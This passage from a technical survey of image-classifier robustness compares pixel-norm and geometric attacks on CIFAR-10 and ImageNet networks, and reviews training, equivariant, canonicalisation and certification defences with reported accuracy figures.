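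Converting to success rates also accounts for differences in the networks' accuracy before the attack. The L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network labelled only 80.21% of unmoved pictures correctly, so its 6.02% accuracy under attack corresponds to a success rate of 92.5%.

### Current results for pixel-norm attacks

AutoAttack is the usual test for pixel-norm defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". AutoAttack should leave undefended networks with almost no accuracy, because ordinary PGD at 8/255 already reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50s in the WaveTransform study to 0.06% on CIFAR-10 and 0.01% on ImageNet. PGD's success rates were therefore above 99.9%, while Engstrom and colleagues' grid search reached 97.0% and 58.6% on other networks.

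Defended networks do much better. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack. The ten networks that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from its CIFAR-10 list have accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255. The best of the ten dates from 2023, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists what appears to be the same network in fifth place, so the top network presumably scores higher.

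*VanillaBench* (2026) reports lower accuracy under attack for defended CIFAR-10 networks, 27% to 64%, perhaps because it leaves out some of the strongest networks. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the range is 26% to 64%. One of the best ImageNet networks, a large Swin transformer, correctly labelled 78.80% of unaltered pictures and 62.12% of attacked ones, so the attack succeeded on 21.2% of the pictures that the network had first labelled correctly.

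The closest figure for rotation comes from Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 ImageNet network, whose accuracy fell from 76.14% to 52.76% under the grid search, a success rate of 30.7%. The networks differ in design and age, and the budgets have no common unit, so this doesn't show that pixel changes are easier to defend against. A direct comparison would run the grid search on the leaderboard's networks. *Auto-ART* tests those networks with L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes), but these are all pixel-norm attacks.

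### Does robustness carry over?

In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, training a network against one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. Training against both kinds protected against both, but with some loss of accuracy. Two networks were each trained against only one kind, and the lower of their accuracies against that kind was 71.0%. Without any trade-off, a jointly trained network could have kept the same accuracy against the stronger attack for each picture, but it kept 65.7%. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 91.4% and 83.8%.

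Robustness to one pixel norm conflicts with robustness to another about as much as it does with robustness to geometric attacks, so the loss of accuracy is not specific to geometric attacks. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both L-infinity and L1 changes, it reached 61.1% accuracy out of a possible 66.2%.

The pictures that resisted one attack were mostly the same pictures that resisted the other. If resistance to pixel changes and resistance to movement were independent, the joint CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against the stronger attack on each picture would have been about 52% (0.696 × 0.752), instead of 65.7%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

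Rowe and colleagues also trained networks against several attacks, and found that alternating between the attacks during training was critical for a good balance. Their best method still did worse than the specialised networks in every setting except the one that combined pixel changes with rotation and shift.

In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found that training networks with PGD made them more robust to small warps but less robust to rotations and related movements. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised average accuracy under warps from 9.34% to 72.29% and lowered average accuracy under rotations and related movements from 57.28% to 18.94%. Each average covers several strengths of the attack. Results on MNIST and Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, went in the same directions.

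The gain against warps is plausible because a small warp mainly changes pixel values beside edges, and PGD training prepares a network for small pixel changes. The gain may not extend to larger warps, and STBA still fooled adversarially trained networks on most pictures.

The loss against rotations is less certain, because Sun and colleagues used gradients to search for harmful movements. Their standard network's accuracy of 57.28% is close to the 62.69% that remained under gradient search in Engstrom and colleagues' test and far above the 2.80% that remained under grid search, although the budgets differ. Even training on warps and movements together lowered the rotation score, to 40.96%. This drop makes sense if gradient search mostly fails to find harmful movements for the standard network, but it would be strange if the score measured real robustness.

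*Can we have it all?* avoids the search problem by measuring random rotations. On CIFAR-10, training a VGG16 on rotations of up to 180 degrees raised its accuracy on randomly rotated pictures from 33.99% to 83.78%. But the wider the range of training rotations, the more often small pixel changes altered the network's labels. Networks designed to handle rotation showed the same trade-off when trained on rotated pictures.

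Whether pixel training appears to harm performance on rotated pictures depends on the measure. *Can we have it all?* reports that networks trained with larger pixel budgets changed their labels more often when pictures were rotated. Yet the VGG16's accuracy on rotated pictures fell only slightly, from 33.99% with standard training to 33.07% with PGD training, and it rose from 37% to 41% as a share of the network's accuracy on upright pictures.

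Some of the trade-off also comes from how researchers train the networks. Further training a PGD-trained VGG16 on rotated pictures alone reduced its accuracy under PGD from 44.88% to 0.00%. Training on rotations and pixel changes together, both at full strength, gave 32.79% under PGD and 53.69% on rotated pictures. Increasing both gradually during training raised these figures to 36.01% and 61.41%, so the full-strength results were not the limit.

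### What the proofs cover

Experiments show trade-offs in particular networks, while proofs show that a trade-off is unavoidable for a particular kind of data. In the toy problem described earlier, Tramèr and Boneh's proof relies on the attacker being able to move the one strong feature. The setting in *Can we have it all?* keeps that feature in a fixed place, as if it were the pixel at the centre of rotation. Let p be the probability that this feature gives the right label, and s the classifier's accuracy on randomly moved inputs. The paper proves that accuracy under a pixel attack can't exceed

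$$1 - \frac{(1-p)\,s}{p}$$

With p = 0.6 and s = 95%, the limit is about 37%. Raising p to 0.95 raises the limit to 95%, which is hardly a constraint. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this limit, because neither the movement nor a small pixel change can reverse that feature. The paper concludes that the two kinds of robustness can't both be high, but its theorem supports this only when the strong feature is unreliable.

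Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, prove a related result for linear classifiers whose output doesn't change under circular shifts. Such a classifier can use only the average pixel value. For example, suppose the two classes are the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0). If a classifier uses only the first pixel, moving the first row to the decision boundary takes an L2 change of 1. A shift-invariant classifier has to weight all four pixels equally, so subtracting 0.25 from each pixel, an L2 change of 0.5, is enough. The paper extends the argument to infinitely wide networks in some simple cases.

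*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports the opposite effect in trained convolutional networks. Filters built to respond consistently to rotation and scaling improved accuracy under pixel attacks without adversarial training. Both results can be true because Singla and colleagues prove only that invariance can reduce robustness. The positive result is also harder to establish, since it depends on the attacks being strong enough.

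### Attacks unseen in training

A developer can't know which alteration an attacker will choose. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tested networks on 24 kinds of alteration, including rotations, elastic warps, blur, noise and fog. For each picture and each kind of alteration, they tried 50 random settings and kept the most harmful. An ImageNet ResNet-50 had 68.4% accuracy on unaltered pictures and averaged 21.4% across the 24 attacks.

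Networks trained on one alteration became somewhat more robust to others they had not seen, but they remained vulnerable to many, especially those of a different type. Training a single network on all 24 kinds, with one random alteration for each picture, raised average robustness to 50.0% without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that training for different alterations doesn't conflict in the way that training for different pixel norms does. However, the 50.0% covers only alterations the network had trained on.

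This gain would look smaller in practice, because the baseline had no data augmentation. Standard training usually includes random crops, which already gave Engstrom and colleagues' networks some protection. The accuracies for different alterations are also hard to compare, because fifty random settings cover a single rotation angle well but are a weak search for an elastic warp, which has many more parameters.

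### Perceptual distance as a common scale

A perceptual distance tries to measure how different two pictures look to a person, whatever produced the difference. A widely used one is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It passes both pictures through a trained network and compares their features position by position:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-f^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2$$

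Here f is the feature vector at row h and column w of layer l, scaled to length 1, and H and W are the layer's height and width. The weights w come from people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks more like the original.

LPIPS is more useful than a pixel norm for comparing noise, blur and very small warps, because its features depend less on the exact value of each pixel. But like a pixel norm, it doesn't distinguish small shifts from large ones once the shifted features no longer overlap the originals. Suppose a wheel produces the features (1, 0) and the road around it (0, 1). Moving the wheel by one position gives a squared difference of 2 at its old place and 2 at its new one, for a total of 4. Moving it by ten positions also gives 4.

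LPIPS usually relies on an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG, and ManiFool fooled networks of both families with small geometric transformations. An attacker with an LPIPS budget could also search for changes that people notice but that barely affect the LPIPS score. LPIPS can help match pixel, frequency and small-warp budgets, but comparing any of these with a 30-degree rotation still requires tests with people.

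### Do large rotations change what people see?

Some rotations change the correct label. A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so the full range of rotations in *Can we have it all?* includes some that should change an MNIST classifier's prediction. A limit of 30 degrees is much less likely to change the label. Engstrom and colleagues chose it to keep the pictures visually similar, but they report no test in which people labelled the rotated pictures.

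Human errors are unlikely to explain most of the damage on CIFAR-10. If people misread one moved picture in ten, and the attack counted all of these as successes, at least 87% of the originally correct pictures would still be genuine adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues' best defence labelled 81.52% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the same grid search, so most of the moved pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. This evidence is weaker on ImageNet, where their best defence labelled only 56.45% correctly.

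The objection matters more when an attacker has to avoid being noticed, because a 30-degree tilt is plainly visible. Comparing accuracy alone does not account for how visible an attack is.

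## How much vulnerability can training and certification remove?

Training can raise a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from below 10% to about 80%. For rotation alone, one CIFAR-10 classifier is certified to be at least 63.6% accurate at angles up to 30 degrees, with a small chance that the certificate is wrong. There is much less evidence about large photographs, combined movements and attackers who adapt to the defence.

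### Penalising a changed answer

Training on random or worst-of-10 movements teaches a network to label the moved picture correctly, but it never compares the outputs for the moved picture and the original. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml add this comparison in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. For a picture x with label y, their loss is

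$$\max_{x'} L\big(f(x'),y\big) + \lambda \max_{x'} D\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big), \qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where x' runs over the rotated and shifted versions of x, f gives the softmax outputs and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two outputs are equal. Suppose a network gives cat and dog probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the original, but 0.5 each for a rotated copy. The penalty is then 0.22. A network that gave every picture the same answer would pay no penalty at all, so training still needs the ordinary loss.

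Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with the same grid of 775 settings as Engstrom and colleagues. Average accuracy over five runs:

| Training | No attack | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Random movements | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Random movements, with penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst of 10, with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% |
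| Gradient search, with penalty | 89.98% | 78.93% |

Training with the penalty on a single random movement per picture did slightly better than training without it on the worst of ten random movements, and used a fraction of the computation. Gradient search also worked well in training, although it is poor at finding the worst movement for a trained network. With another version of the penalty that compares logits, replacing the ten random draws with five gradient steps raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.80%. Training may not need the hardest movements, only ones that are harder than average.

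The figures with the penalty are slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by accuracy under the grid-search attack on the test images. But the penalty helped over a wide range of λ, and a finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only a little in the cases they checked.

They also prove that, with unlimited data, a network can resist movements without losing any ordinary accuracy. The worst-case loss for a picture is the highest loss among its versions, so giving every version the output of any one of them can't raise it. The proof assumes that pictures fall into separate sets, each holding all the versions of one picture, and that moving a picture within its set never changes the correct label. Limiting rotations to 30 degrees doesn't produce such sets, because a photograph already tilted by 20 degrees can end up at 50.

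The results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fit the theorem better than those on CIFAR-10. Digits in SVHN already vary in tilt. Worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy there from 95.48% to 96.13% on unmoved pictures and from 18.85% to 92.71% under attack. On CIFAR-10, the same training lowered accuracy on unmoved pictures by 1.7 points.

### Training on warps and pixel changes together

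Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, trained networks on pictures that an attack had first warped with a flow field ω and then changed by δ:

$$\bar x = T(x,\omega)+\delta$$

stAdv only discourages uneven warps, but here no pixel may move by more than 0.3 pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture's width. The pixel change has the usual limit of 8/255. At each step, the attack computes the gradient for every displacement and rescales it to length 1, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). It updates the flow field, warps the picture again and only then computes the gradient for the pixel change. This order matters. A network trained on attacks that updated both from one gradient kept only 23.8% accuracy against the combined attack, compared with 53.1% for the two-stage version.

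Accuracy of wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against 20-step attacks:

| Training | No attack | Pixel changes | Warps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes, several steps | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warps, several steps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both, several steps | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Both, one step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

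Joint training with several steps improved resistance to both pixel changes and warps, but lowered ordinary accuracy by nine points compared with training on pixel changes alone. Some overlap between the two kinds of resistance is plausible for such small warps, but the joint networks also trained three times as long and used softened labels, so the warps may not explain all of the improvement.

The figures for the one-step network, which looks best, are less reliable. When Zhang and Wang lengthened the pixel attack from 20 steps to 100, the network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. An attacker who may use both kinds of change can always leave the flow field at zero and change only the pixels, so accuracy against the combined attack can't exceed 52.7%. The 53.1% in the table is therefore too high, and a longer combined attack would probably lower it further.

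### Networks with rotation built in

Equivariant networks build a symmetry into their layers instead of learning it from examples. G-ResNet44, for instance, applies each filter and its mirror image in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. Rotating the input by 90 degrees rotates the filter outputs and moves them between orientations, but doesn't change their values. Their average over all positions and orientations therefore stays the same, and so does the predicted label.

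The earlier filter subtracts from each pixel the one to its left, so it gives zero for horizontal stripes, but a copy rotated 90 degrees responds to them. A network that keeps the larger of the two responses gets the same answer for horizontal and vertical stripes.

The guarantee is exact for quarter turns because they move every pixel to a position another pixel held. A 30-degree turn needs interpolation and pushes the corners out of the frame, so no rearrangement of filter outputs can match it exactly. Of the 31 angles in the grid search, only 0 degrees is a multiple of 90, so the built-in rotation symmetry covers none of the nonzero rotations available to the attacker.

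Built-in symmetry seems to help training but not replace it. Yang and colleagues found that G-ResNet44 kept 16.85% accuracy under the grid search on CIFAR-10, not much more than the ordinary ResNet-32's 9.52%. Training on random rotations raised G-ResNet44's accuracy to 71.64%. This was 13 points above the ordinary network with similar training, but below the ordinary network with worst-of-10 training and the penalty.

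Even the guarantee for shifts can fail if strided layers cause aliasing, as they do in ordinary networks. Schmidt and colleagues also note that such networks need extra computation and memory, and are difficult to design for more complex transformations. A change in camera position is harder still to handle, because it shows new sides of the object.

### Turning the picture back

A defender can instead try to undo the movement before classifying the picture. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, do this without retraining the classifier. Their method, FoCAL, makes several transformed copies of the input and passes on the one that looks most typical. For rotations of ImageNet pictures, it tries eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and picks the copy with the lowest score

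$$E(x)=\operatorname{mean}_c\, s_c(x)-\tfrac12\max_c\, s_c(x)$$

where s_c is the similarity that CLIP computes between the picture and the name of class c. Suppose an upright picture has similarities of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.10 to three class names, and a tilted copy has 0.20, 0.16 and 0.15. Both average 0.17, but the upright picture scores 0.02 and the tilted one 0.07, so FoCAL chooses the upright one. In some other tasks, FoCAL adds a second score from Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

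ImageNet accuracy, with the turned pictures rotated at random to one of the eight angles:

| Classifier | Upright | Upright, FoCAL | Turned | Turned, FoCAL | Turned, perfect correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCAL recovers much of the accuracy lost to rotation, but it also wrongly rotates some upright images. For the vision transformer, it gains 12.4 points on rotated images and loses 6.7 on upright ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 35% of images are rotated. That threshold is about 40% for ResNet50 and 22% for CLIP. In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues distinguished upright images from rotated ones with 95% accuracy, which might let a system skip unnecessary corrections.

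FoCAL addresses changes of viewpoint by using a generative model to build a three-dimensional object from the picture and render it from other sides. Singhal and colleagues tested it on CO3D frames for which the classifier gave the correct class a probability below 0.3. FoCAL raised accuracy on these frames from 5.71% to 49.5%, but rotating them at random raised it to 38.8%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from replacing views that were selected because the classifier failed on them.

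The rotation search takes about eight times the computation of ordinary classification with CLIP. By the paper's upper estimate, five steps of the diffusion score would bring this to about 56 times. Most of the work can run in parallel, so the delay can grow less than the computation.

Singhal and colleagues report no test of FoCAL against any attacker. An attacker who knows about FoCAL could exploit it in at least two ways. With eight copies 45 degrees apart, a picture tilted by 22.5 degrees has no upright copy, so FoCAL leaves it at least 22.5 degrees off. The attacker could also use PGD, which can follow the gradients of CLIP's similarities, to find a small pixel change that makes CLIP favour the wrong copy.

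### Filters, compression and frequency noise

Defences that remove selected frequencies work mainly against attackers who don't account for the defence. An attacker can treat a low-pass filter as another layer of the network and compute gradients through it. stAdv defeated the averaging filter this way in Xiao and colleagues' test.

Filtering protects a classifier less than the share of energy removed suggests. For a linear score with weights w, a change of L2 size ε can lower the score by at most ε times the length of w. If a filter removes half of the energy in w (its squared length), the length falls to 71% of its original value, and the attacker needs a change only 1.41 times as large to lower the score by the same amount. The filter also removes some of the image's detail.

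The rounding in JPEG compression gives an attacker no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth curve, as in AdvDrop, or rely on queries, as Guo and colleagues did.

Rounding can also magnify a change. With a step size of 10, JPEG stores DCT weights of 12 and 14 both as 10, but it stores 16 as 20. Raising a weight by 4, from 12 to 16, therefore raises the stored value by 10. An attacker who knows the step sizes can look for weights close to a rounding threshold.

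Frequency augmentation adds noise from chosen frequency bands to the training images. This can move the weakness elsewhere. For example, training with noise lowered accuracy on foggy images. Adversarial training within one band is stricter than training with random noise, but Maiya and colleagues' results suggest that it protects best in that band.

### Bounding every picture a movement can produce

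A certificate has to cover every angle in the range, whereas a grid search checks only some of them. One way to get a certificate is to bound the values each pixel can take over that range.

The crudest bound is an interval from the pixel's lowest value to its highest. It treats the pixels as independent, so one pixel may have its value at 0 degrees while its neighbour has its value at 30, and the resulting picture matches no rotation. DeepG, a method from 2019, instead places one straight line below and one above the curve of each pixel's value against the angle. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use several lines on each side:

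$$\max_j\,(a_j\theta+b_j)\;\le\; G(\theta)\;\le\;\min_j\,(c_j\theta+d_j)$$

G(θ) is the pixel's value after a rotation by θ. Suppose the range of θ has length 1, and the value stays at 0.2 for the first half and then climbs steadily to 0.8 as an edge passes. An interval encloses an area of 0.6. The best pair of straight lines, one above the curve and one below, encloses 0.3. Using two lines below reduces the area to 0.15, because the lower bound then follows the curve exactly.

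Batten and colleagues construct the lower bound as follows, and the upper one in the same way:

1. Compute the pixel's value at randomly chosen angles.
2. Fit lines that stay below all these values and as close to them as possible.
3. Calculate how far the lines could rise above the curve between the sampled angles, using a maximum slope derived from the interpolation formula.
4. Lower the lines by that amount.

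The third step makes this a proof, unlike GeoRobust's estimate from measured slopes.

A separate program, called a verifier, carries the bounds through the network and calculates the smallest lead the correct class could have. If the lead is positive, no movement in the range changes the label. If it is negative, the picture may still be safe, because the bounds include some pictures that no movement can produce.

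On a small CIFAR-10 network with 68.5% ordinary accuracy, Batten and colleagues certified 66.0% of pictures against a rotation of 2 degrees combined with a 2% shear, compared with 54.2% for DeepG. Most of the gain came from a stronger verifier, since straight-line bounds with the same verifier reached 65.0%. On MNIST, they split the rotation range into ten parts and proved each one separately, which certified 92.9% of pictures against 30 degrees of rotation, compared with 87.8% for DeepG.

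The shape of the bounds matters more without such splitting. In a sample of 50 MNIST pictures, extra lines raised the share certified for rotations of up to 10 degrees from 20% to 48% on a small convolutional network. The average check took 17 minutes. A six-layer network without convolutions had almost no certified pictures at 15 degrees. Loose bounds widen further in each layer, so the method becomes less useful as networks grow deeper.

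### Voting with a known chance of error

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by a vote over the network's predictions on many randomly transformed copies of it. The vote provably can't change within a certain range of transformations, and proving this doesn't require tracking bounds through the layers. *TSS* (2020) and GSmooth (2022) build on this idea.

Suppose the random angles follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ, and the network gives the correct label with probability p. If rotations added up exactly, turning the input by θ would only move the centre of the curve from 0 to θ. The correct label then keeps its majority whenever

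$$|\theta| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. With σ = 20 degrees and p = 0.9, the limit is 25.6 degrees. In the worst case, all the angles with wrong answers lie beyond 25.6 degrees on one side, where they make up 10% of the votes. They reach half of the votes only when the attacker moves the centre of the curve that far.

The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of votes, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability. If all of 1,000 votes are correct, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the formula certifies about 49 degrees with the same confidence.

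Interpolation complicates the argument, because moving a real picture twice doesn't give exactly the same result as making the combined movement once. For example, two half-pixel shifts erase the earlier stripes, which a single whole-pixel shift would keep. A certificate for rotation also has to account for this difference. GSmooth uses a small network to approximate the transformation.

The certificate belongs to the vote, not to the network used alone. Engstrom and colleagues' voting was similar but came without a proof.

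### How close the certificates come to the attacks

Wang and colleagues collected results for CIFAR-10 in their GeoRobust paper. For the first four methods, the table gives the share of pictures certified. For grid search, it gives the share that survived the attack:

| Method | Kind of result | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 30° | Scaling up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Proof | 20.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
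| DeepG | Proof | 62.5% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| GSmooth | Proof with stated probability | 65.6% | Not given | 54.3% |
| TSS | Proof with stated probability | 70.6% | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| Grid search | Attack | 74.8% | 66.4% | 63.4% |

At 30 degrees, TSS's certified accuracy is within three percentage points of the accuracy found by grid search, while DeepG's falls 56 points short. If the TSS and grid-search figures are for the same classifier, its true accuracy under the worst rotation is almost certainly between 63.6% and 66.4%.

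But the rows don't all come from the same test. Wang and colleagues ran the grid search on a ResNet101 that the TSS developers had trained and released. They copied the other figures in the table from the TSS and GSmooth papers, and they don't say which network DeepG certified. Methods like DeepG work best on small networks, so part of its gap may come from a different network or different training. The TSS figure may also be for the vote, and the grid-search figure for the network alone. The attack reported for TSS left accuracy at 69.4%, three points higher than the grid search did, so either the classifiers or the searches differed.

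Certification by smoothing is possible on ImageNet but slow. Wang and colleagues report that TSS takes about 1,200 seconds per ImageNet picture for a single kind of movement. At that rate, 500 pictures would take roughly a week on one machine. GeoRobust's estimate takes 2.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues could not reload the ImageNet classifiers from TSS, so they do not compare the two methods directly on ImageNet. *TSS* lists greater efficiency and tighter certificates as future work.

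Combined geometric transformations are harder to certify. Wang and colleagues write in one place that TSS can't handle them and in another that it handles them inefficiently. Methods that bound pixel values can handle combinations, but splitting the ranges soon requires a lot of computation. Halving the ranges of rotation and shear gives 4 parts to prove, while splitting each of four ranges into ten gives 10,000. None of these certificates covers the 30 degrees of rotation and 3 pixels of shift that Engstrom and colleagues' attack allows on CIFAR-10.
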